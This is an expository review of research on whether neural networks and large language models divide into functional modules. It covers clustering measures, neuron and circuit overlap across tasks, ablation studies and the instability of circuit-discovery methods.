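Suppose a network's edges have a total strength of 20 and we divide its neurons into two groups. If the edges inside each group have a total strength of 9 and the edges between the groups have a total strength of 2, each group's volume is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If those totals are instead 5 and 10, the volumes are still 20 but the n-cut rises to 1. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut takes too long in a large network, so Filan and colleagues used a standard approximation, spectral clustering, usually with 12 groups.

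Any network with a few very large weights will look somewhat clustered, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer at random and measured the n-cut again. Six large networks trained to classify photographs were all more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Results for smaller networks varied. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared each network, after most of its weights had been removed, with 320 shuffled versions of itself. Every network trained on small pictures of clothing was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions. Only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, passed the same test, and half were less clusterable than every shuffled version.

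If clusters come from separate computations, a task with separable steps should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues tested this with images of two digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were chosen at random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would help to read each half separately. Networks trained on addition were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions than networks trained on naming, but their n-cuts were no lower.

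In a follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues, much of the same team, tested whether the clusters matter for what a network does. They split the clusters by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. An unusually large number of clusters were important, meaning that removing them lowered accuracy more than removing most of the random groups did. But on average, clusters were often no more important than random groups, and in one network trained on CIFAR-10, clusters based on the weights were less important.

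The clusters also did not specialise by type of object. If a cluster served to recognise dogs, removing it should hurt accuracy on dogs much more than on lorries. In all five kinds of network tested this way, removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly, on average, than removing a random group. There was better evidence that clusters respond to particular visual features, because a single artificial image could usually excite a cluster more strongly than a random group. Hod and colleagues recommend using clustering to screen for groups worth studying, which is a reasonable conclusion from these results.

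The method doesn't transfer easily to language models. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 forum post, points out that attention moves information between token positions, so it isn't clear how large the graph should be. The author instead compared the activations that ten texts produced in two models from Meta's OPT family. The machine-learning papers produced similar activations to one another, and so did the pieces of code, but the news articles did not. The author found no strong evidence for or against modules.

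The post also proposes a demanding test. If a model has a module for writing code, the model should continue a passage of Shakespeare with code when researchers remove everything else. This would show that the module is sufficient for a whole family of tasks. Most of the studies below test only whether damaging some parts of a model impairs some abilities more than others.

### Grouping the parts of a language model

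Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) returned to network analysis with larger parts in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. The "modules" of the title are a model's weight matrices, such as the one that computes the queries in a particular layer. The researchers studied Llama 2 and two related chat models, each with about 7 billion weights.

The researchers asked ChatGPT which cognitive skills each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets required. They then pruned the model separately for each dataset, removing the weights that mattered least to it, and recorded how much of each matrix remained. Combining the two sets of results links skills to matrices:

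link(skill, matrix) = Σ (how often a dataset needs the skill) × (how much that dataset needs the matrix)

where the sum runs over all the datasets. Finally, they grouped together matrices with similar links.

These groups had distinct mixtures of skills. But when the researchers grouped the skills by the matrices they relied on, the resulting groups did not match the usual categories of cognitive science, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. Training only the matrices linked to a set of skills changed the weights more than training an equal number of randomly chosen matrices, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the matrices worked best. The researchers concluded that skills are spread across interacting parts of the model and are less localised than in the human brain.

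The study is weak evidence against modules made of parts smaller than a weight matrix. One matrix can serve thousands of neurons with different functions, so the study would not detect a sharp division inside it. The study also links skills to matrices only indirectly, through datasets. If the datasets that require planning usually require working memory too, the method can't show which of the two skills relies on a matrix. The training experiment tests where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where it already performs it.

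Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted individual neurons from every layer of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Their method sorts neurons and texts at the same time, pairing each group of neurons with a group of texts on which those neurons are unusually active. It starts from a rough division and moves one neuron or text at a time to increase

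(average activation within the paired groups) × (balance between the groups).

The size of a paired group is its number of neurons times its number of texts, and the balance is the harmonic mean of the groups' sizes. Two groups of size 100 have a balance of 100, but groups of size 199 and 1 have a balance of about 2. This prevents the method from putting almost everything into one group.

The groups were easy to give labels such as programming, mathematics and writing. When the researchers asked for 20 groups instead of 10, the programming group split into narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. With 15 groups in the largest model, a linear classifier could identify a text's category 82% of the time from the average activity of each group. With groups from k-means, a much simpler clustering method, the classifier was right 79% of the time.

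These results mainly support the claim that information about a text's subject can be read from the activity of groups of neurons. The method must put every neuron into exactly one group, and the researchers choose the number of groups, so it would divide any network into separate groups. Neurons that are active together on computer code may also do quite different things with it. Testing whether the groups are modules would require removing each one and seeing which tasks the network then fails.

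### Do experts specialise by subject?

Mixture-of-experts models have groups built into their structure, but this design does not guarantee that one expert will handle law and another chemistry. The router chooses experts separately for each token, and it could sort tokens by spelling or part of speech instead of by subject. The two-group network that Béna and Goodman studied also shows that separate groups may specialise only weakly.

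In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that routers explain much of the apparent selectivity of neurons. This suggests that routers sort tokens consistently, but it does not show that they sort them by subject. To show that, a study would need to separate subject from vocabulary, for example by checking whether the word "cell" goes to different experts in a biology paper and a prison memoir. It would also need to show that disabling the experts that handle biology damages answers about biology much more than answers about other subjects.

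Researchers can train a model's experts to specialise. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (Han et al., 2026) reports that giving experts specialities modelled on those of the brain made a model easier to interpret and steer without harming its reasoning. Because the researchers deliberately encouraged this division, it is not evidence that ordinary training produces one.

### Comparing the parts that tasks need

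Researchers who start from a task don't have to guess what a group of neurons is for. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used learned masks to identify the individual weights that a given function relies on. Researchers can then compare the masks for two functions to see how many weights they share.

Other researchers have borrowed a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) applied the same comparison to language models and selected the units whose activity differed most. Removing these units damaged the models' performance on language tasks, but Han and colleagues report that results were mixed when AlKhamissi and colleagues extended the method to kinds of reasoning.

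*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) gives another explanation for the damage. Language models contain a few outlier units with activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Methods that select units by large differences in activity will tend to pick these outliers, and even slightly inaccurate values for them can ruin a model's performance. Setting them to zero might therefore harm performance on language tasks even if the units have no special role in language. Comparing them with randomly chosen units would not rule this out, because a random sample would contain few outliers. A better control would use units that have equally large activations but do not distinguish sentences from made-up words.

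Hanna and colleagues traced circuits instead. They wanted to know whether language models separate formal linguistic ability, which includes grammar and the meanings of words, from functional ability, which includes reasoning, factual knowledge and keeping track of a situation. They used five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The formal tasks were:

- making verbs agree with their subjects
- choosing "he" or "she"
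- using words such as "ever" only where grammar allows them
- naming the category that a thing belongs to
- forming plurals of invented words

The functional tasks included the indirect object task, tracking which box contains an object, recalling the colour of an object, choosing a year later than a given one, and naming capitals.

For each task and model, researchers ranked the edges with EAP-IG and kept the smallest set that reached 85% faithfulness as the circuit. If models used one set of parts for all formal tasks, the circuits for those tasks would overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, 0.11 between a formal circuit and a functional one, and 0.11 between two functional circuits. Much higher overlaps were possible, since the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country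 had an overlap of 0.43. Grouping the tasks by circuit overlap did not separate formal tasks from functional ones.

The overlap might arise because the functional tasks are also written in language, so their circuits have to include the parts that handle grammar. To check this, the researchers traced circuits for arithmetic in symbols and for repeating random tokens. These circuits still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones. Every circuit in the study also contained every MLP block in the model, which the researchers call an "MLP backbone". Removing the edges common to all tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

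Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another, gave more support for separation. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on which task the circuit came from. Grouping tasks by these scores separated the formal ones. Hanna and colleagues defend this measure because it gives more weight to important edges, while overlap counts every edge equally. Still, the circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. The results suggest a modest similarity among formal tasks, not a single set of parts that performs them all.

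Shared parts could also be useful building blocks. In *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose ModCirc, a method that looks for pieces of circuits that several tasks reuse. They say a good piece should do the same thing in every task, consist of parts that are close together, appear in many tasks, combine sensibly with other pieces, and belong to a manageably small collection. Such a piece may not be a module in the sense of the third claim, because a piece that appeared in every task would score best for reuse, but a module has to be largely unneeded for some tasks. ModCirc's search also favours pieces that combine sensibly and whose parts are close together, so finding such pieces does not show that a network naturally divides that way.

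### Forty-six tasks in six large models

The best evidence for modules in language models comes from Han and colleagues, who compared far more tasks in larger models. Their 46 tasks fall into four domains, which they chose to match four networks in the human brain:

- Language has 8 tasks, including several kinds of agreement and the formation of plurals.
- Formal reasoning has 20, covering arithmetic, logic and the output of short computer programs.
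- Physical reasoning has 9, such as judging whether an object will float or whether a stack is stable.
- Social reasoning has 9, such as inferring how people feel, what they want or whether they have behaved acceptably.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", or a prompt about a person who "just won the competition" and one about a person who "just lost" it. The researchers used a task in a given model only if the model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The six models had 24 to 123 billion weights and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

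The researchers calculated an attribution score for every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt and summed the scores over all the pairs. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In every model, overlap was higher within domains than across them, by a factor of 3.5 to 5.9.

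The researchers also used an algorithm to group the tasks by their overlaps, without giving it the domain labels. They compared the resulting groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The index was 0.78. This shows that the four domains are close to the best division into four groups, but not that four is the right number, since the researchers set the number of groups in advance.

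To test whether the neurons matter causally, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and interfered with them during another. For example, they might run the model on "132 − 129 =" while giving the neurons for subject–verb agreement the activations they would have had for "130 − 129 =". If subtraction relies on these neurons, the swap should push the model towards answering 1 instead of 3. Across all ordered pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not.

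The table gives the results by domain. The last two columns show the two directions of a double dissociation: how much a domain's neurons harm other domains, and how much other domains' neurons harm it.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on its own tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss caused by other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
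| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |

Language has the clearest separation. Ablating its neurons reduced accuracy on other language tasks about 44 times as much as on tasks in other domains. The ablation result for social reasoning was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.07 and 0.15), although its neurons overlapped significantly more with one another than with those of other domains.

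Formal reasoning also has a large influence on the overall average because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the average loss from 25.9 to about 19 points, which is still several times the loss across domains.

In one open-ended example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5 32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the model still explained the physics correctly but made grammatical errors. When they instead zeroed the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

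### Could the wording of the tasks explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. For example, physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. The apparent modules might therefore consist of neurons that represent a task's topic but do none of the reasoning.

Han and colleagues first checked this by repeating the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million weights. It got both versions right on 77% of pairs in the language tasks, but on only 3–9% in the three reasoning domains, because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its overlaps were 2.7 times as high within domains as between them, but nearly all of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6, which was borderline statistically significant. The prompts alone therefore do not produce the full pattern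 in every model. But GPT-2 also represents topics less well than a model hundreds of times its size, so this control can't fully separate the effects of topic and reasoning.

In the second check, the researchers compared the prompts directly. They used four methods to measure how similar the tasks were, grouped the tasks by each measure, and compared the groups with the four domains.

| What determines the grouping | Match with the four domains |
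|---|---|
| Overlap between the tasks' top neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.39 |
| Word embeddings | 0.36 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 32B's starting token vectors | 0.04 |

An embedding here is a vector that represents the meaning of a word or sentence. The neurons matched the domains much better than any of these measures did. The regression results were more mixed. Belonging to the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap after controlling for similarity of wording, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with sentence embeddings as the control, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other measures. Similar meaning probably explains some, but not all, of the grouping.

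The format of the tasks may also contribute to the overlap within a domain. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a new case, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. Many of the arithmetic tasks are variants of one another, with the same operation written in symbols or in words. Neurons that handle a template or produce a number as the answer would raise the overlap even if they did no physical or mathematical reasoning. A useful further test would present all four domains in the same set of formats, so that tasks from different domains could share a format.

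### How separate are the domains?

An overlap of 12.9% is low for a module, since it means that two tasks with the same number of top neurons share only about 23% of them. For tasks in different domains, the shared proportion is about 6%. The tasks are still far from completely separate, because two random selections of 0.1% of neurons would have an overlap of only about 0.05%. These figures suggest that each task has many neurons of its own and shares more of the rest with related tasks than with unrelated ones. Because the scores are totals over all of a task's examples, they do not show that the model uses the same neurons each time.

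The separation depends heavily on how many neurons one counts. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with different cut-offs.

| Neurons counted for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains part of the change. But the ablations showed the same trend. In Qwen2.5 32B, interfering with the top 5% of neurons lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points between them. The neurons with the strongest effects are therefore the most specialised, and they work alongside many others that several domains share.

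The size of the losses also depends on the kind of intervention. Giving a neuron its activation from the alternative prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers used average activations instead, again in Qwen2.5 32B, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses within a domain were still larger than losses between domains. But the model can still perform fairly well without the normal activity of these neurons, perhaps because other neurons can do the same work.

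The most important neurons for all four domains lie mainly in the same middle and late layers, although only language also has many in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that early language processing prepares the input for later reasoning, but their measurements do not trace this flow of information. They measured only MLP neurons, not attention heads, and only at the last token of the prompt, so a neuron that detects that "keys" is plural several words before the verb would not appear in the results.

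The comparison with the human brain is less well supported than the division between tasks. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains from general knowledge of the four brain networks, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested directly against brain activity. The claim that language models share the brain's organisation depends on those assignments being right about people, although the overlap and ablation results do not. Brain recordings from people doing the same 46 tasks would show whether the boundaries fall in the same places.

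### Why two studies of similar tasks disagree

Hanna and colleagues found little sign of a separate set of parts for language, while Han and colleagues found that language was the most separate domain. Differences in the tasks are unlikely to be the main reason for this disagreement, because both studies tested subject–verb agreement, words such as "ever", categories and invented plurals, and Han and colleagues took some of their material from the earlier paper.

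The overlap among language tasks was also similar in the two studies, at 15% in the circuits that Hanna and colleagues traced and 9.9% in the later study. The overlap between language tasks and everything else differed much more, at 11% in Hanna and colleagues' circuits and 1.0% in the later study.

The choice of parts could explain much of this. Hanna and colleagues mostly treated each MLP block as a single part, so two tasks that used different neurons in the same block would appear to share it. They repeated their analysis with what they call neurons, but these were entries of the vectors that components add to the residual stream, not the hidden units inside MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues showed that such entries give much larger circuits than hidden units do, so they are a poor choice for detecting a fine division of work.

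The cut-off may matter just as much. Hanna and colleagues kept enough edges to reproduce 85% of a model's performance, which includes many parts with small effects. Han and colleagues kept only the neurons with the largest effects. When they widened their selection to 5%, the average overlap between domains rose to 10.2%, close to the earlier figure. The models in the later study were also larger and trained to follow instructions. Repeating both analyses on the same model would show how much each of these differences contributes.

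## Are a task's circuits stable across examples and different from other tasks' circuits?

Both of those studies combined the scores from all of a task's examples, so the model may not use the resulting circuit on any single example. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore traced a separate circuit for each example. This let them measure consistency, the extent to which the same parts recur across a task's examples. They also measured specificity, which is how much more performance on a task drops after removing its own circuit than after removing another task's.

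### Measuring consistency and specificity

An example's circuit, Cᵢ, consists of the parts with the highest attribution scores on that example, usually the top 10%. The task's circuit, S_P, consists of the parts that appear in at least a share P of the examples' circuits. The measure of consistency is

Reuse@P = average over all examples of |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

which is the fraction of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Here is an invented task with four examples.

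| Example | Components in its circuit |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | a, b, c, e |
| 3 | a, b, f, g |
| 4 | a, c, h, i |

If P is 50%, a component must appear in at least two of the four circuits, so the task's circuit is a, b and c. It covers three quarters of each of the first two circuits and half of each of the others, so Reuse@50% is 62.5%. If P is 100%, only component a qualifies and reuse falls to 25%.

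The specificity gap for a task A is

(A's loss of accuracy without its own circuit) − (A's average loss without each other task's circuit).

Suppose a model gets 90% of additions right. Ablating its addition circuit lowers accuracy to 30%, while ablating the circuits for two other tasks lowers it to 80% and 70%, respectively. The gap is the 60-point loss from the first ablation minus the average loss from the other two, or 60 − 15 = 45 points. If all three ablations had lowered accuracy to 30%, the gap would be zero, even though ablating the addition circuit would still lower accuracy by 60 points.

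### Whole components and neurons give opposite results

Li and Subramani tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion weights. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, the indirect object task, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They traced circuits on 1,000 examples of each task, then set the ablated parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 others. The table shows the results when P is 50%.

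| Parts | Tracing method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were stable across examples, but removing a task's own circuit hurt its performance hardly more than removing another task's circuit. With neuron circuits, removing the task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's, but few of the neurons recurred across examples. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros produced the same contrast between component and neuron circuits.

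The low specificity of component circuits comes partly from how the model is divided into components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. The top 10% is 24 components, and under EAP-IG 20 to 24 of them are MLP blocks, depending on the task. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 blocks must share at least 18. A model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at almost any task.

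Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks shared from those that belonged to only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components that belonged only to addition's circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the components that belonged only to its circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

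At the neuron level, reuse of 3.9% is above chance, since almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 random selections. But about 96% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit are still outside the task's circuit. Ablating the few neurons that recur reduced accuracy more than ablating equally many random neurons did, and the difference was about half of the models' original accuracy.

The indirect object task was an exception, because ablating its recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. A further test on Gemma 2 2B, which used features learned by sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left the model's accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the prompts'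 shared template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

A low reuse score may therefore reflect different content rather than a different procedure. A model that always adds numbers in the same way might still need different neurons for 47 + 63 and 12 + 35. But a model might also have no single way of adding. Earlier research found that language models do arithmetic with separate heuristics, and reuse scores alone can't distinguish separate heuristics from one procedure applied to different numbers.

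Learned features otherwise behaved much like neurons. Average reuse in Gemma 2 2B was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from the addition task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many parts as the neuron circuits but were not much more stable.

The tracing method also affects the result. Component circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task overlapped by an average of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by an average of 0.56. A component circuit therefore depends more on the method than on the task. Neuron circuits depend more on the task, since the two methods' circuits for one task had an overlap of 0.16 and circuits for different tasks had almost none. This is another reason to prefer neurons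 when looking for a division between tasks.

### Why a traced circuit changes

The circuits researchers find also change when they repeat the same procedure on slightly different data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied this using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the indirect object task, subject–verb agreement and choosing a later year.

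To test how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts, the researchers drew 100 new datasets from each original one, picking prompts at random and allowing repeats, and traced a circuit for each. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges.

Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge varied across prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the average effect. The standard deviation often exceeded the average when the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching, a fast approximation.

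An average score can be reliable even when scores vary between prompts. With 1,000 independent prompts and a standard deviation of half the average, the standard error would be 0.5/√1000, or 1.6% of the average. The circuit can still change if many edges score close to the cut-off. If 20 edges out of 100 drop out and 20 others replace them, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. Méloux and colleagues say they can't rule out that borderline edges explain some of their results. Overlap counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core would look unstable if its borderline edges kept changing.

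Better scoring can reduce this kind of variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in activation, while CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step between the two prompts by the change at that step:

score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in activation during step k)

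EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, while CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 10, and from 0.1 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The output then rises by 1. EAP-IG gives 1 × (10 + 0)/2 = 5, while CEAP gives the correct value, 10 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 1. In tests on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

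Méloux and colleagues found an average circuit overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts, which suggests that wording matters less than sampling. But they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the averages for paraphrasing and sampling cover different tasks. Wu and colleagues found a much larger effect of wording by tracing each example separately. In GPT-2 small, their agreement templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Averaging over a mixture of templates would hide such a split.

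Wu and colleagues argue that no one can try every template, so it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping these would use one circuit for all of a task's templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may only mean that each remaining part is used for more functions.

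In another test, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the starting vectors. Which parts of the model seemed important depended on the amount of noise. Small and large amounts may affect different parts, in which case each result is correct for the amount of noise used.

The circuit found for a task can change with the threshold and other settings. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 10 edges and another gave one of 28. Their overlap was 0.086, which is what three shared edges would produce. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of prompts. On the indirect object task, the circuits had at most 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. They reproduce the model's behaviour too poorly for the same comparison to show whether its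 mechanism is stable.

Some apparent instability comes from how faithfulness is calculated. Wu and colleagues found an agreement prompt on which a circuit's score was about 20 away from the ideal value of 1. The score is the circuit's effect divided by the model's, so effects of 0.05 and 0.01 give a score of 5, even though they differ by only 0.04. Most of the extreme scores came from prompts on which the model's effect was close to zero.

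### Circuits for variants of one task

Testing whether a circuit still works on a new version of its task gives more information than counting shared edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test with 32 variants of four tasks, using GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The variants changed the wording, complexity or subject matter but kept the underlying task the same. In one of the tasks, entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to say what one of the boxes contains.

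For each pair of variants, the researchers tested each variant's circuit on the other variant's prompts. They counted the transfer as a failure when the transferred circuit was less faithful on those prompts than the other variant's own circuit, by more than random variation would explain.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
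| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

In one of the largest failures, a circuit traced in Qwen2.5 7B on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Circuits for sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated string of tokens, transferred every time.

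The 86 pairs that worked only one way have more than one explanation. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers may contain everything needed to add two, while a circuit for adding two may lack something needed to add three. The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence of different mechanisms. Overlap would have been a poor guide to transfer, since median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways and 0.55 for pairs that worked one way. It was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

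Rai and colleagues also showed that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit traced on a mix of both sets of prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. All but 2% of its edges were in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who believed that the mixed prompts were a single task could not have told from the faithfulness score that the circuit contained two mechanisms.

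The proposed remedy is to group examples with similar attribution scores, then trace a circuit for each group. This grouping completely separated different tasks and largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs that failed in both ways. However, only four of those pairs gave circuits that clearly worked on different variants. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than dividing the examples at random.

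Even when two circuits share a component, that component may receive different information in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced the signals that cause each attention head to attend where it does on a single prompt. GPT-2 small's circuits for the indirect object task fell into two clusters, according to the order of the names. One name mover head was important in both, but it received a signal marking the second item of a pair when the right answer was the second name, and relied on more general cues about repeated structure when the right answer was the first. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

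They found a similar pattern across languages. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but the signals between them often differed by language, which a count of shared components would not show.

### Shared parts as reusable operations

Low specificity may reflect how the model works rather than a failure of the tracing method. Copying a word or finding an earlier mention of it is useful for many tasks, and a model could learn each operation once and reuse it wherever needed. Li and Subramani raise this possibility and suggest that such reuse might help models generalise.

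Evidence suggests that related tasks reuse circuit components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the indirect object task with one about the colours of objects. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads, and interventions supported the view that the tasks share some computational steps. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) found that circuits for similar string-editing operations overlapped and could be combined to represent more complex operations. If circuits can be combined, they probably contain usable operations and not just parts that every task needs.

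Li and Subramani argue that overlap between related tasks isn't enough to show a reusable operation, because their component circuits also overlapped between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. The other two attended to relevant words whatever the task, which is closer to a reusable operation.

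Tasks may also share only the step that produces the answer. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), attention heads selected on symbolic prompts also affected the answers to prompts in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt required a yes or no answer, so the experiment can't show whether the heads weigh evidence in both cases or only help produce "yes" or "no".

If a model's parts specialise by operation, comparing whole tasks is a poor way to detect it. Suppose one set of parts copies words and another compares numbers. Two tasks that each require both operations would have the same circuit, so the specificity gap would be zero even though the parts are highly specialised. A better experiment would include some tasks that require copying but not comparison, and others that require comparison but not copying. Ablating the copying parts should then damage only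 the tasks that require copying. The heads shared by the indirect object and colour tasks would be good candidates for this test.

### Can neurons divide by domain if examples use different neurons?

The low consistency of neuron circuits seems to conflict with the finding of Han and colleagues that neurons in six larger models divide by cognitive domain, but in both studies the neurons selected for a task mattered much more to it than the neurons selected for unrelated tasks did. To select neurons, Li and Subramani required each one to recur across examples, while Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the examples and kept the neurons with the highest totals.

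A neuron can have a high total without being used consistently across examples. Suppose 100 neurons are used for arithmetic, and each problem uses a different 20 of them. A neuron scores 10 on the problems that use it and 0 on the rest, so its total over 1,000 problems is about 2,000. A general-purpose neuron that scores 1 on every problem has a total of 1,000. Ranking by totals puts the 100 arithmetic neurons first, although each appears in only a fifth of the problems' circuits and Reuse@50% would exclude them all. The ranking would also select the same neurons for any two arithmetic tasks that drew on this pool, and different neurons for a grammar task.

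The results of Han and colleagues are consistent with this. Ablating the neurons for one formal-reasoning task made a good share of the answers on other such tasks wrong, so those neurons matter for more than a few problems with extreme scores. Most answers stayed correct, as one would expect if many problems relied on other neurons.

Li and Subramani's result fits less well, because they found almost no overlap between the neuron circuits of different tasks, apart from the two sets of science questions. Han and colleagues would class both addition and logical expressions as formal reasoning, so the circuits for those two tasks should have overlapped somewhat. The evidence is weak, however, because four of the five models scored only 57–72% on the logical expressions, where guessing gives 50%. The studies also differed in model size, the number of neurons selected and the token positions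 measured.

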